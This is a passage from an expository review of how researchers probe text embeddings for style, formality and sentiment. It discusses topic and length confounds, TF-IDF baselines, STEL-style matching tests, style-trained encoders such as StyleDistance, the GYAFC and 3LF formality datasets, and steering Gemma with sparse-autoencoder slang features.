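Sentence length can mislead in the same way. Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, used English newspaper sentences that people had rated for complexity. The complex half averaged 24.84 words and the simple half 13.95, so a probe could do well by measuring length alone.

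Punctuation is another easy cue. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) trained an embedding to represent style and sorted Reddit comments into seven groups by their vectors. In one group, 97% of the comments had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the others.

Sometimes a single word can be mistaken for style. Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) built an embedding called LISA in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*. Each entry estimates how likely a statement such as "The author is cautious" is to be true of a text. The entry for that statement could be high for any text containing the word "caution", whether or not its author was being cautious.

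A formality probe that detects topic is measuring the wrong thing, because topic is not part of formality. Most definitions of style do include punctuation and word choice, so a probe that relies on them may be detecting formality correctly. But its accuracy is then not evidence that the encoder provides more information than a simple count of words and punctuation marks.

### A topic detector that reaches 80%

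Suppose a researcher tests a formality probe on 1,000 sentences from two sections of a forum. People tend to write more formally about their careers than about their hobbies, so the labels are uneven:

| Forum section | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | 400 | 100 |
| Hobbies | 100 | 400 |

Half of the sentences are formal, so random guessing would get 50% right on average. A detector that uses only topic gets 800 of the 1,000 sentences right, or 80%, as in the earlier example of business and sport.

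Now suppose that two probes both reach 86%. One relies mostly on topic and the other on wording. Their scores differ sharply once the researcher separates the 800 sentences that fit the pattern from the 200 exceptions:

| Probe | Fits the pattern | Exceptions | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on topic | 98% | 38% | 86% |
| Relies on wording | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The topic-reliant probe is right on less than half of the exceptions. If formality were unrelated to topic, half of the sentences would be exceptions, and this probe's accuracy would fall to 68% while the other's stayed at 86%. On a forum with the opposite pattern, where hobbyists write formally and job seekers don't, the topic-reliant probe's accuracy would be 50%.

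This check requires only a topic label for each test sentence. It complements the control that shuffles formality labels within each topic, which would score about 80% here.

### Matched pairs and the split

Matched pairs remove the link between topic and label. If every informal sentence has a formal version with the same content, each topic occurs equally often with both labels, so a classifier that uses only topic scores 50%.

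Pairs also allow a stricter test. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a content part and a style part, as in the earlier four-sentence example. The two versions of a sentence have the same content part, which cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other:

w·h_formal − w·h_informal = w·(style part of h_formal − style part of h_informal)

Given a formal and an informal version of the same sentence, a researcher can count how often the probe gives the formal version the higher score. A probe that detects only topic gives both versions the same score.

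Both sentences in a pair have to go into the same set, training or test, because splitting them distorts the measured accuracy. If "Gimme a hand!" is in the training set and "Could you assist me?" is in the test set, a probe that has memorised this request as informal will mislabel the formal version, which makes the accuracy too low. The accuracy can also be too high when a dataset contains several rewrites of each sentence. ASSET, one of the collections that Rivera Soto and colleagues include in STEB, has ten simplified versions of each Wikipedia sentence. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can label the test versions correctly just by recognising their content.

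Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz (2025), in *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings*, trained a logistic regression on frozen first-token vectors to tell eight English Bible translations apart. The translations contain the same verses, so topic doesn't help. The probe reached 50.9% accuracy with BERT-large and 55.9% with RoBERTa-large, compared with about 12.5% by chance. The vectors must therefore contain information about wording, although a few characteristic words may account for much of the result.

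Rewriting a sentence in another style can also introduce differences other than style. In one pair from *Does It Capture STEL?*, the simplified sentence has a grammatical mistake and no full stop. In another, the simplified sentence leaves out side effects that don't involve the liver. If such differences are common enough, a probe can learn to detect the rewriting instead of the style.

### Testing on a new domain

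Researchers can train a probe on one source, such as forum posts, and test it on another, such as emails. A probe that learned to associate careers with formality should do worse on a source where that association is weaker.

Rivera Soto and colleagues used embeddings, without training a probe, to judge whether two neighbouring passages had the same author. A change of topic often indicates a change of author in the easy test sets, but not in the hard ones. The embedding all-mpnet-base-v2, trained to represent meaning, had an AUROC of 0.87 on the easy sets and 0.44 on the hard ones, slightly worse than chance. The embedding from *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* scored lower on the easy sets (0.79) but higher on the hard ones (0.66), so a researcher who tested only on the easy sets would have chosen the wrong embedding for recognising style.

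A probe's accuracy on a new domain can mislead whether it falls or holds steady. It may fall because formality takes a different form in emails, or because different annotators used a different threshold for what counts as formal. It may hold steady because the new domain has the same confound. If people also write formally about careers in emails, a probe that relies on topic will still be accurate.

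### Word counts as a baseline

The quickest check is to train a classifier on TF-IDF vectors, which are weighted word counts with no word order and no information from the encoder. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain that 65% probe accuracy looks like a positive result next to a 50% chance level, but not if the TF-IDF classifier reaches 70%.

MLP probes were trained to separate 461 image captions containing ambiguous verbs from 461 ordinary captions. A probe using the first-token vector from BERT's first layer reached 58%, while TF-IDF reached 66%. The probe's score was above chance, but it isn't evidence that BERT represents ambiguity, because TF-IDF scored higher using only word frequencies.

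Bhattacharya and colleagues found a more general problem with BLiMP, a benchmark of template-generated sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a mistake. They trained classifiers to label the sentences one at a time, and those using only TF-IDF features solved many of the 67 tasks, including 19 of the 26 syntactic tasks and most of the semantic ones, where they were almost perfect. The researchers conclude that BLiMP is unsuitable for probing grammaticality.

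The examples suggest why this happens. One pair is "There was a rug disappearing" and "There was every rug disappearing". If the same template produces hundreds of pairs, the word "every" may be enough to identify the ungrammatical sentences. Agreement tasks are harder to solve this way. In "this sketches", both words also occur in grammatical sentences, so a classifier has to consider them together.

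The sentences in each BLiMP pair are closely matched in content, but a classifier can still use surface cues to tell them apart. Matching can even make these cues stronger, because the classifier needs only the few words that differ. A formality dataset would have the same flaw if every formal version replaced "can't" with "cannot".

Beating a TF-IDF baseline does not rule out every shortcut. Bhattacharya and colleagues' probes consistently beat TF-IDF on sentence complexity, but software often scales TF-IDF vectors to a fixed norm, which hides how long a sentence is. A probe that beats TF-IDF may therefore still rely on sentence length, and ruling this out would require a separate baseline that uses only length.

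### STEL, step by step

*Does It Capture STEL?* introduced a test that controls for content and needs no probe. It measures whether the similarities between embeddings reflect style. Each item consists of two matched pairs with unrelated content:

| Role | Text | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | "r u a fan of them or something?" | informal |
| Anchor 2 | "Are you one of their fans?" | formal |
| Sentence 1 | "Oh, and also, that young physician got an unflattering haircut." | formal |
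| Sentence 2 | "Oh yea and that young dr got a bad haircut." | informal |

The task is to match each sentence to the anchor in the same style:

1. The encoder turns all four texts into embeddings.
2. The researcher computes the similarity of each anchor to each sentence, usually as a cosine.
3. Each of the two possible matchings gets a penalty, which is the sum of (1 − similarity)² over its two pairs.
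4. The matching with the smaller penalty is the encoder's answer.

Suppose anchor 1 has a similarity of 0.3 to sentence 1 and 0.5 to sentence 2, and anchor 2 has a similarity of 0.4 to sentence 1 and 0.3 to sentence 2. The correct matching pairs anchor 1 with sentence 2 and anchor 2 with sentence 1. Its penalty is 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61, which is lower than the wrong matching's 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, so the encoder passes. It can't rely on content to find the match, because both anchors are about fans and both sentences are about a haircut.

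STEL has 815 items on formality, 815 on simplicity, 100 on contractions and 100 on digits used as letters, as in "4ever". Five crowdworkers attempted each candidate item on formality and simplicity, and the test includes only those that at least three solved. This excluded about a tenth of the formality candidates and a third of the simplicity candidates.

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. Comparing only punctuation gives 0.58 on formality but 0.92 on contractions. The share of capital letters even solves every contraction item, because a contraction removes lower-case letters. The formality items are therefore much better evidence that an encoder captures more than surface features. Comparisons between studies are risky, though. RoBERTa's base model scored 0.63 on formality in *Does It Capture STEL?* and 0.83 in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*

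### Adding a distractor with the same content

An encoder can pass STEL even if style has very little influence on its embeddings, because content never competes with style. Wegmann and colleagues therefore created a harder variant, STEL-or-Content. They take a STEL item and replace the sentence that has the same style as anchor 2 with anchor 2 itself. In the example, anchor 1 is still "r u a fan of them or something?", but the options are now:

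- "Are you one of their fans?", which has the same content in a different style
- "Oh yea and that young dr got a bad haircut.", which has the same style but different content

The correct answer is the haircut sentence, whose similarity to the anchor was 0.5. If the two sentences about fans have a similarity of 0.8, the encoder that passed the STEL item fails this one.

Patel and colleagues ran both tests on SBERT, an encoder trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. SBERT scored 0.78 for formality on STEL and 0.00 on STEL-or-Content. The base RoBERTa model, which has no such training, scored 0.83 and 0.09. Guessing would score 0.50 on either test, so the STEL-or-Content results show that both encoders consistently matched sentences by content rather than formality.

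A formality probe can still work on embeddings that score 0.00 on STEL-or-Content. The score reflects which property dominates the embedding, whereas a probe can ignore that property and test whether formality is decodable. Ostheimer and colleagues' logistic regression on RoBERTa-large, for instance, correctly classified 79.4% of sentences in a standard formality dataset.

A perfect score may also be impossible. The construction guarantees only that anchor 2 is more formal than anchor 1. If the difference is small, anchor 2 may be closer in style to anchor 1 than the supposedly correct answer is. In a sample of 301 formality items from *Does It Capture STEL?*, using one anchor instead of two lowered the share of items that the majority of annotators got right from 89% to 74%, and those items did not even include a distractor with the same content.

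### Embeddings trained for style

Researchers can also change the encoder so that style dominates its embeddings. Wegmann and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on triplets of Reddit comments, each with an anchor, another comment by the same author and a comment by someone else. The encoder learned to place the two comments by the same author closer together. This assumes that authors write in a consistent style, but they also return to the same topics. To make topic less useful for recognizing the author, Wegmann and colleagues took the other person's comment from the same conversation as the anchor, and compared this with two less strict ways of choosing it.

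The table shows each version's AUROC for recognising authors and its score on the formality items of STEL-or-Content. In the harder authorship test, comments by different authors came from the same conversation.

| Source of the other author's comment in training | Authors, random test pairs | Authors, same conversation | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the data | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
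| Same Reddit section | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The version trained without any control does best on random pairs, but it loses most of its advantage over chance when topic no longer helps to tell authors apart. The version trained within conversations performs about the same in both cases. It can still use some content cues, though. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one comment in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors.

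In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found triplets in this training data that did not control for content at all. In one, the anchor and the comment by the same author both praise a Spider-Man game, while the other person's comment is about something else. They replaced the assumption about authors with matched pairs written by GPT-4, using 100 pairs for each of 40 features such as formal tone, active voice and contractions. Human annotators who checked some of these pairs agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

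A StyleDistance triplet has an anchor *a*, a positive *p* in the same style with different content, and a negative *n* that paraphrases either *a* or *p* in a different style. Training minimises

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1),

where *f* is the encoder. The loss is zero only if the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by a margin of 0.1 in squared distance. When the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, the encoder can achieve this only by giving style more weight than content.

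The final model also uses the Reddit triplets for half of its training data. The last column below averages STEL-or-Content scores over formality, simplicity, digits used as letters, contractions and emojis.

| Encoder | STEL, formality | STEL-or-Content, formality | STEL-or-Content, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Trained on Reddit triplets | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
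| StyleDistance | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, synthetic data only | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Formality scores improve greatly, but the averages are still well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. StyleDistance solves every STEL item on contractions but only 20% of the corresponding items with a distractor. Patel and colleagues also retrained the synthetic-only version without the features in the test. Its formality score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, and to 0.49 when they also removed related features. The training therefore transfers to unfamiliar features, but less well the more they differ from those in training.

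*iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) compared the synthetic and Reddit triplets as training data for one BERT-type encoder. The encoder scored 91.5% on a style-or-content test after training on the synthetic triplets and 27.5% after training on the Reddit ones. This gap overstates the general advantage of synthetic data, because 40 of the 45 style features in the test came from the same collection as the synthetic triplets.

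Training on labels for small style changes does not always help. Ostheimer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognise changes such as a different tense, then trained probes for broader styles. One training method raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the Bible versions from 55.9% to 60.8% but lowered it on Amazon review sentiment from 75.2% to 67.1%. Contrastive training, which pulls sentences in the same style together, mostly reduced accuracy. The researchers suggest this may be because their contrastive training, unlike StyleDistance's, did not contrast sentences with the same content.

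### STEB

STEB, which Rivera Soto and colleagues published in June 2026, has 96 datasets in seven languages. Of these datasets, 58 cover the styles of authors (including AI systems), 12 cover registers such as formal or polite language, 9 cover demographic groups and 7 cover individual linguistic features. The rest cover genres, dialects and historical periods. The tasks are clustering, deciding whether two texts belong together, finding texts by the same author, matching texts by style as in STEL, and probing.

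None of the 40 models tested was best at everything. Embeddings that retain some information about content did well at recognising authors, who often write about distinctive topics. StyleDistance ranked first on the score based on the definition of style in Wegmann and colleagues' survey.

The probing task uses product reviews, blog posts, Reddit comments and Stack Exchange posts. Software computes 46 features for each text. Twelve describe things such as words, characters, syllables and punctuation, and 34 count parts of speech, such as adjectives. Rivera Soto and colleagues divide the values of each feature into five equally large bins, train a probe on frozen embeddings to predict the bin, and average the accuracies. Chance accuracy is 20%. They describe the probe as a logistic regression in the main text but as a small MLP in the appendix.

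The labels are countable linguistic features, not formality or sentiment. Most of the counts rise with text length, so a probe that detects length could probably do well on many of them. STEB includes formality in the matching task instead, where one dataset has messages at five levels of formality, from an original such as "Lol your always so convincing." to "You are consistently persuasive."

The table compares probing accuracy with accuracy on the matching task when the options include a distractor on the same topic. Both are in percent.

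| Model | Probing | Matching with a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 61.3 | 10.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 57.9 | 9.9 |
| StyleDistance | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| TF-IDF n-grams | 55.7 | 5.6 |
| Surface and part-of-speech features | 53.3 | 24.9 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 45.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 43.0 | 24.1 |

The TF-IDF vectors, which here count single words or characters and short sequences of them, come within 2.2 points of RoBERTa-large on probing. This is unsurprising because the labels are also counts. Surface and part-of-speech features from the software that produced the labels reach only 53.3%, which is more surprising because they presumably include many of the counts that the probe has to predict. This kind of probe may therefore not score highly even when given the right information.

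StyleDistance was trained from RoBERTa-base, so comparing them shows what style training changed. Accuracy with a distractor rose from 10.3% to 44.2%, but probing accuracy fell by 3.4 points. The training made style more prominent in the embeddings without making the individual features easier to decode. However, StyleDistance had an advantage in the matching task because its training data overlapped with two of the eleven datasets. Without those two, its lead over the embedding trained on Reddit triplets shrinks from 12 points to about 2.

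Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading embedding model for meaning, scores higher than RoBERTa-large when there is a distractor, but this is weak evidence that it captures style. On items with one anchor and two options, an encoder with random similarities would score 50%, while one that always followed content would pick the distractor every time and score 0%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was also barely above chance at deciding whether two texts had the same author, so its similarities may contain little information about style or authorship.

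### Can style be fully separated from content?

The case for separating style from content is strongest for narrow features. A writer can change "it is" to "it's" without changing the meaning. The results for formality also show that training can greatly reduce how much content influences an embedding. Patel and colleagues built StyleDistance on the idea that style can vary while content stays almost constant, and they expect simple features such as contractions and long words to combine into more complex styles.

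Others argue that some content belongs to style. Patel and colleagues, who developed LISA, doubt that the two can be separated, because what people write about is part of what makes them recognisable. They had filtered the statements behind LISA's entries to exclude content, but about 3% still described it, including one about words related to a game. Rivera Soto and colleagues also say that style and content may overlap. Even the StyleDistance paper acknowledges that features such as sarcasm are hard to separate from content, and that GPT-4 could produce only approximate paraphrases for them.

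Formality is harder to separate from meaning than contractions are, but easier than sarcasm. Calling a haircut "unflattering" is more formal than calling it "bad", but it is also more specific. Formal and informal versions of a sentence can therefore be close enough in meaning for a useful test without being identical. Sentiment can't be fully separated from meaning, because the positive and negative versions of a sentence make opposite claims.

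A probing study can avoid settling this dispute by holding the topic constant while the opinion varies, as recent work on sentiment does, or by varying the wording while the message stays roughly the same. The result then applies to the distinction the researcher controlled, which may be narrower than "style".

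## Formality

What a formality probe learns depends largely on how people produced its labels. In one widely used English dataset, people rated the formality of sentences on a scale. In another, they rewrote informal sentences to make them more formal.

### Ratings on a scale

*An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication* (Pavlick and Tetreault, 2016) analysed 11,274 sentences from news, blogs, professional emails and the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers. Five people rated each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), and the average became its label. Linguists do not agree on a definition of formality, so the raters were given only a brief description and told to follow their instincts.

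| Genre | Sentences | Average rating | Agreement | Word-count model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 4,977 | −0.7 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Blogs | 1,821 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Emails | 1,701 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| News | 2,775 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Agreement is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if their ratings are unrelated. The last two columns show the rank correlation between the ratings and each of two models' predictions. One model uses only words and short phrases, and the other adds grammar, punctuation, word vectors and other features. Both models do worst on news, where the raters also agreed least.

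An average formality rating near the middle of the scale can reflect either agreement that a sentence is neutral or disagreement among raters. All five raters placed "You should try herbal peppermint tea." between −1 and 1. A message that addressed a governor by title but included "go to hell" got ratings from −3 to 3, averaging −0.6.

A yes-or-no label loses more information. With a cut-off at 0, a sentence rated 0.2 gets the same label as one rated 2.8 but a different label from one rated −0.2. A probe can use the ratings directly if it skips the sigmoid and looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

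L = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the average rating of sentence *i* and hᵢ is its embedding. This is called ridge regression, and Pavlick and Tetreault used it for their models. One of their tests was in effect an early formality probe, because its only input was the average of fixed word vectors. It reached 83% to 87% of the full model's correlation, while the words and short phrases alone reached 84% to 91%. The vectors therefore had no advantage over a simple record of which words occurred.

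The models also transferred unevenly between genres. Training on Yahoo Answers instead of the target genre lowered the correlation by only 0.05 or 0.06, but training on news instead of Yahoo Answers lowered the correlation on Yahoo Answers by 0.23. Capitalisation is one likely reason. Capitalisation features alone reached half of the full model's correlation on Yahoo Answers, but only 24% to 37% in the other genres.

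Formality also differs from politeness. When Pavlick and Tetreault applied their formality model to Wikipedia discussions that people had rated for politeness, its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with the ratings, so a formality probe is a poor substitute for a politeness probe.

### Rewrites with a yes-or-no label

Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, built Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), a much larger collection made up of about 110,000 matched pairs. From the Yahoo Answers sections on entertainment and music and on family and relationships, they took sentences that a classifier had scored as informal, and crowdworkers wrote a formal version of each. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story." became "You have to consider both sides of the story." The formality items in STEL come from GYAFC.

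The pairs control for topic and largely for length. In the entertainment section, the originals average 11.93 words and the rewrites 12.56. But the label "formal" means only that a sentence is the rewritten version. When people rated 500 of the entertainment pairs on the scale from −3 to 3, the originals averaged −1.23 and the rewrites 0.38, which is closer to "neutral" (0) than to "somewhat formal" (1).

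Many of the edits were also superficial. According to automatic counts on the training data, 51% of the rewrites changed capitalisation, 69% changed punctuation and 61% replaced non-standard forms such as "r" for "are". Rao and Tetreault wrote a rule-based program that makes such changes, for instance capitalising first words, expanding contractions and replacing slang from a list. Its output had an average rating of −0.59, which closed about 40% of the gap between the originals and the human rewrites (0.64 of 1.61 points).

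A researcher could test a probe by applying these rules to the informal sentences and measuring how far the probe's score moves towards its score for the human rewrites. If the score moves much more than 40% of the way, the probe probably relies more on capitals, punctuation and spelling than people do when they judge formality.

### Are GYAFC's formal sentences formal?

*Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) checked GYAFC's formal labels. Of about 100,000 sentences labelled formal, an existing formality classifier also classified 91.1% as formal. GPT-4o, applying stricter criteria to a sample of 1,000, classified only 98 as formal.

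Yu and colleagues cite the same work for the classifier used for the 91.1% figure as for a multilingual classifier that they tested separately on sentences with extreme human ratings. The multilingual classifier labelled all of those sentences formal, including the ones people had rated very informal. If the two are the same model, the 91.1% figure is weak evidence about GYAFC.

GPT-4o's instructions described formal language as using hedging phrases such as "it appears that", passive constructions and nominalisation (using a noun where a verb would do, such as "determination" for "determine"). Casual language was described as relaxed but grammatically clean, and informal language as containing slang, emojis, unusual spellings or mistakes. But GPT-4o could answer only "formal" or "informal", so casual sentences counted as failures. The other 902 sentences are therefore a mixture of casual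 and informal language.

Yu and colleagues base the criteria on a theory that places texts on a continuum of formality according to how much they rely on nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles rather than pronouns, verbs and interjections. The theory has no cutoff above which language counts as formal. In this theory, formal language also avoids vagueness, whereas hedging often makes a statement vaguer. A plain, correct sentence can fail the criteria just because it has no passive or nominalisation.

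Some evidence supports GPT-4o's judgments. It accepted every sentence rated very formal (above 2.5) and rejected 97.6% of those rated very informal (below −2.5). But GYAFC's rewrites average 0.38, and nobody tested the judge on the middle of the scale, where most of the disputed sentences probably are. Three human annotators confirmed that GYAFC often labels casual language as formal, but Yu and colleagues give no human figure to compare with the 98 in 1,000.

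The criteria are too strict for deciding whether a sentence is more formal than its original, but reasonable for deciding whether it would suit an official report. The human ratings already suggested that few of the rewrites would suit one. A probe trained on GYAFC has therefore learned to separate casual forum posts from tidied-up versions of them. Its accuracy does not show that it can distinguish neutral from formal prose, because the dataset contains few clear examples of formal prose.

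Yu and colleagues offer a replacement called 3LF, with 1,500 sentences in each of three versions (informal, casual and formal). GPT-4o wrote the new versions and people revised them. When GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, was trained on 3LF instead of GYAFC, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for rewriting informal text formally rose from 0.06 to 0.88. But GPT-4o also judged the results, using much the same criteria as it had for writing the dataset, so the gain partly reflects agreement with those criteria.

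A probing study that uses 3LF would also need to control for sentence length, because 3LF's formal sentences average 80 characters and its informal ones 49. In GYAFC, Yu and colleagues measured averages of 51 characters for formal sentences and 56 for informal ones.

Changing formality can also change sentiment. When GPT-4o was given a plain instruction to rewrite formal sentences informally, a sentiment classifier detected a shift in 14% of cases. Matched pairs therefore do not guarantee that a formality probe measures formality independently of sentiment.

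### A direction from seven pairs

Researchers can also use pairs to find a formality direction without training a classifier. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) did this in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* with just seven pairs of words and phrases, including "yeah" and "yes", "ten years" and "decade", and "my dad" and "father". They tested BERT-era encoders, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

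If fᵢ is the vector of the formal member of pair *i* and gᵢ that of the informal member, the direction is

d = (1/7) Σᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ).

This is again a difference of means, here computed from only 14 short texts. A new text with token vectors h₁, …, h_T gets the score

s = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, d).

A sentence's formality score is the average cosine similarity between the formality direction and each token. Lyu and colleagues also tried the highest cosine similarity instead, on the theory that one very formal word can set the tone.

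The test was to pick the more formal of two texts with similar meanings. This suits GYAFC because each rewrite only has to be more formal than its original. The table shows percent accuracy using averaged cosines. For the encoders, Lyu and colleagues used validation data to choose the best model and layers.

| Method | Words and phrases | GYAFC sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 51.2 | 51.8 |
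| Rarer words count as more formal | 61.0 | 41.4 |
| Fixed word vectors | 76.8 | 82.8 |
| Encoder, one layer | 68.7 | 82.4 |
| Encoder, average of several layers | 67.6 | 86.7 |
| Encoder, average of several layers, standardised | 75.2 | 79.9 |

With only seven pairs, the method can memorise little of the task, so probe capacity is hardly a concern. Fixed word vectors reach 82.8% on sentences although they ignore context, and the best encoder scores only 3.9 points higher. Most of what the method detects in GYAFC is therefore the formality of individual words. Word frequency does worse than chance on sentences, perhaps because misspellings and slang are rare, as formal words are.

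The encoders did worse than fixed vectors on isolated words and phrases. One reason may be that encoders normally process words in context. Another is that their vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarities. A few vector entries with very large values cause much of this crowding.

A large entry can distort the score. Suppose formality is the second entry, so that *d* = (0, 1), and two words have the vectors (20, 1.5) and (10, 1). The first word has the higher formality entry, but its cosine with *d* is only 0.07, against 0.10 for the second, because its large first entry makes the vector longer. Standardising with the means and standard deviations of these two words changes the vectors to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their cosines with *d* are then 0.71 and −0.71, so the first word correctly scores higher.

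Lyu and colleagues standardised the embeddings with the means and standard deviations of the 14 seed texts. With averaged cosines, this raised the encoders' accuracy on words from 67.6% to 75.2%, still slightly below fixed vectors (see table). With the highest cosine, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.9%, clearly above the 76.0% for fixed vectors. They also tried subtracting the mean and removing the directions of greatest variation, and replacing each entry by its rank. No correction was best in every case, and with averaged cosines all of them lowered the encoders' accuracy on GYAFC sentences. Fourteen short texts may be too few to estimate what ordinary sentences have in common.

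### Informal language across languages

The seed pairs are all English and mostly differ in vocabulary. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for signs of informality that do not depend on the particular word or language. They collected 8,621 examples in English, Hebrew and Russian of words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire", which can refer to a blaze or mean that a film was excellent. GPT-4o-mini supplied many of the labels, and in manual checks at least 92% of the examples it labeled slang were correct.

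They read the vectors of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT at the ambiguous word, not pooled sentence embeddings. They then passed each vector through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. This dictionary has 131,072 entries, called features, and most are inactive for any given word. For each feature *i*, Kialy and colleagues computed

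Δᵢ = P(feature *i* active | slang) − P(feature *i* active | literal).

One feature in layer 20 was active for 59.9% of slang uses and 7.8% of literal uses in English. The figures were 24.0% and 2.8% in Hebrew, and 28.8% and 1.3% in Russian.

They listed the 100 features with the highest Δᵢ in each language. In layer 20, ten features were on all three lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one, so most of the signal was specific to one language. To test whether ten shared features could be a coincidence, they shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and made new lists each time. The shuffled lists shared 0.74 features on average and 7 at most. Layer 9 had nine shared features, also more than any shuffle produced.

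This control shows that the overlap depends on the labels, but not that it reflects informality alone. Five words account for 78.5% of the Hebrew slang examples, and "bomb" is among the five most common slang terms in both Hebrew and Russian. If some words occur as slang more often than others, features for those words' meanings could also appear on the lists. Shuffling the labels separately for each word would test this, much like the within-position control. About half of the shared features promote words such as "dudes", "vibes" and "dope" when projected onto the model's vocabulary, which is evidence against this explanation. However, some of the promoted words, such as "awesome" and "coolest", express approval, and Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that slang and literal uses can differ in emotion and topic as well as in register.

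They then tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They averaged the directions of the ten shared features, scaled the result to length 1 to get *v*, and added it to the model's layer-20 vector *h* at every generated token:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the text less formal, and a negative α should make it more formal. The model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages at six values of α from −150 to 100. GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). The table shows the correlation between α and this rating, so a negative number means steering worked as expected. The last column shows how well GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with human ratings of 30 completions, where Kialy and colleagues compared them.

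| Language | Used to find the features | Steering correlation | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −0.506 | 0.768 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.398 | 0.474 |
| Russian | yes | −0.505 | 0.368 |
| German | no | −0.458 | 0.803 |
| Japanese | no | −0.508 | – |
| Hindi | no | −0.425 | – |
| Thai | no | −0.499 | – |
| Georgian | no | −0.328 | – |
| Amharic | no | −0.437 | – |

Steering worked about as well in the six new languages as in the original three. Their average formality fell from 0.548 at the strongest formal setting to 0.245 at the strongest informal one. German is closely related to English, and Amharic belongs to the same family as Hebrew, so Japanese, Thai and Georgian are harder tests of whether the features are independent of language. But nobody checked the judge in those three languages, and its ratings matched human ones only weakly in Russian.

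Strong steering can damage text, and a judge might mistake damaged text for informal text. To check for this, Kialy and colleagues also steered with five random sets of ten features, in English and German only. The correlations averaged 0.006 in English and −0.060 in German, compared with −0.791 and −0.743 for the shared features in the same test. This rules out a general effect of disturbing the model in these two languages. In all nine languages, about 10% of the completions switched to another language, usually English, and more often with informal steering. Some of the measured shift may come from those completions.

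It is less clear that the features shared by all three languages have a special role. Kialy and colleagues also steered each source language with features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two languages but not for that language. The correlations in layer 20 were stronger, from −0.724 to −0.770. These sets may include some of the ten shared features, but the result still suggests that features well beyond this small overlap help control the informality of the model's output.

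### Style axes found without labels

In *Sampling Reveals Style* (September 2026), Mallavarapu and Gu describe a method that needs no labels. They had a language model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness. They averaged the token vectors of each answer at the second-to-last layer and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the 30 averages varied most. They then steered the model both ways along each direction, and another language model named the difference between the resulting texts. The names included "formality" and "sarcasm".

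Eight people listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched something on these lists, but with DeepSeek-7B-Chat only 35.3% did, because its answers varied mainly in structure. Most of Qwen3.5-4B's directions were stable when the sampling was repeated with nine random seeds.

Mallavarapu and Gu also ran a text-only control, applying the same analysis to embeddings of the finished answers. Only 38.4% of those directions matched, and most reflected length or shared vocabulary. However, the embeddings came from all-mpnet-base-v2, which did poorly on STEB's style tests, so an encoder trained for style would be a fairer comparison. The 72.8% figure also covers every kind of style, so it does not show how accurately the method measures formality.

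## Sentiment

People express opinions largely through words such as "wonderful" and "awful". These words are easy to detect, which is mainly why sentiment probes often reach accuracies above 90%. They also make up much of what a sentence claims, so sentiment is less clearly a matter of style than formality or slanted wording.

### Changing the sentiment changes the message

Researchers who build style-transfer systems ran into this problem when they tried to make positive sentences negative without changing the content. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of such systems, discusses replacing "my son enjoyed the delicious pizza" with "my son hated the delicious pizza", which changes one word but reverses the message. *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?* (2018) points out that treating sentiment as style can therefore lead to a contradiction. *Text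 Style Transfer* (2020) also doubts that sentiment is a style, although it counts sentiment and formality transfer among the most popular benchmarks. None of the dataset groups that Rivera Soto and colleagues collected for STEB is for sentiment.

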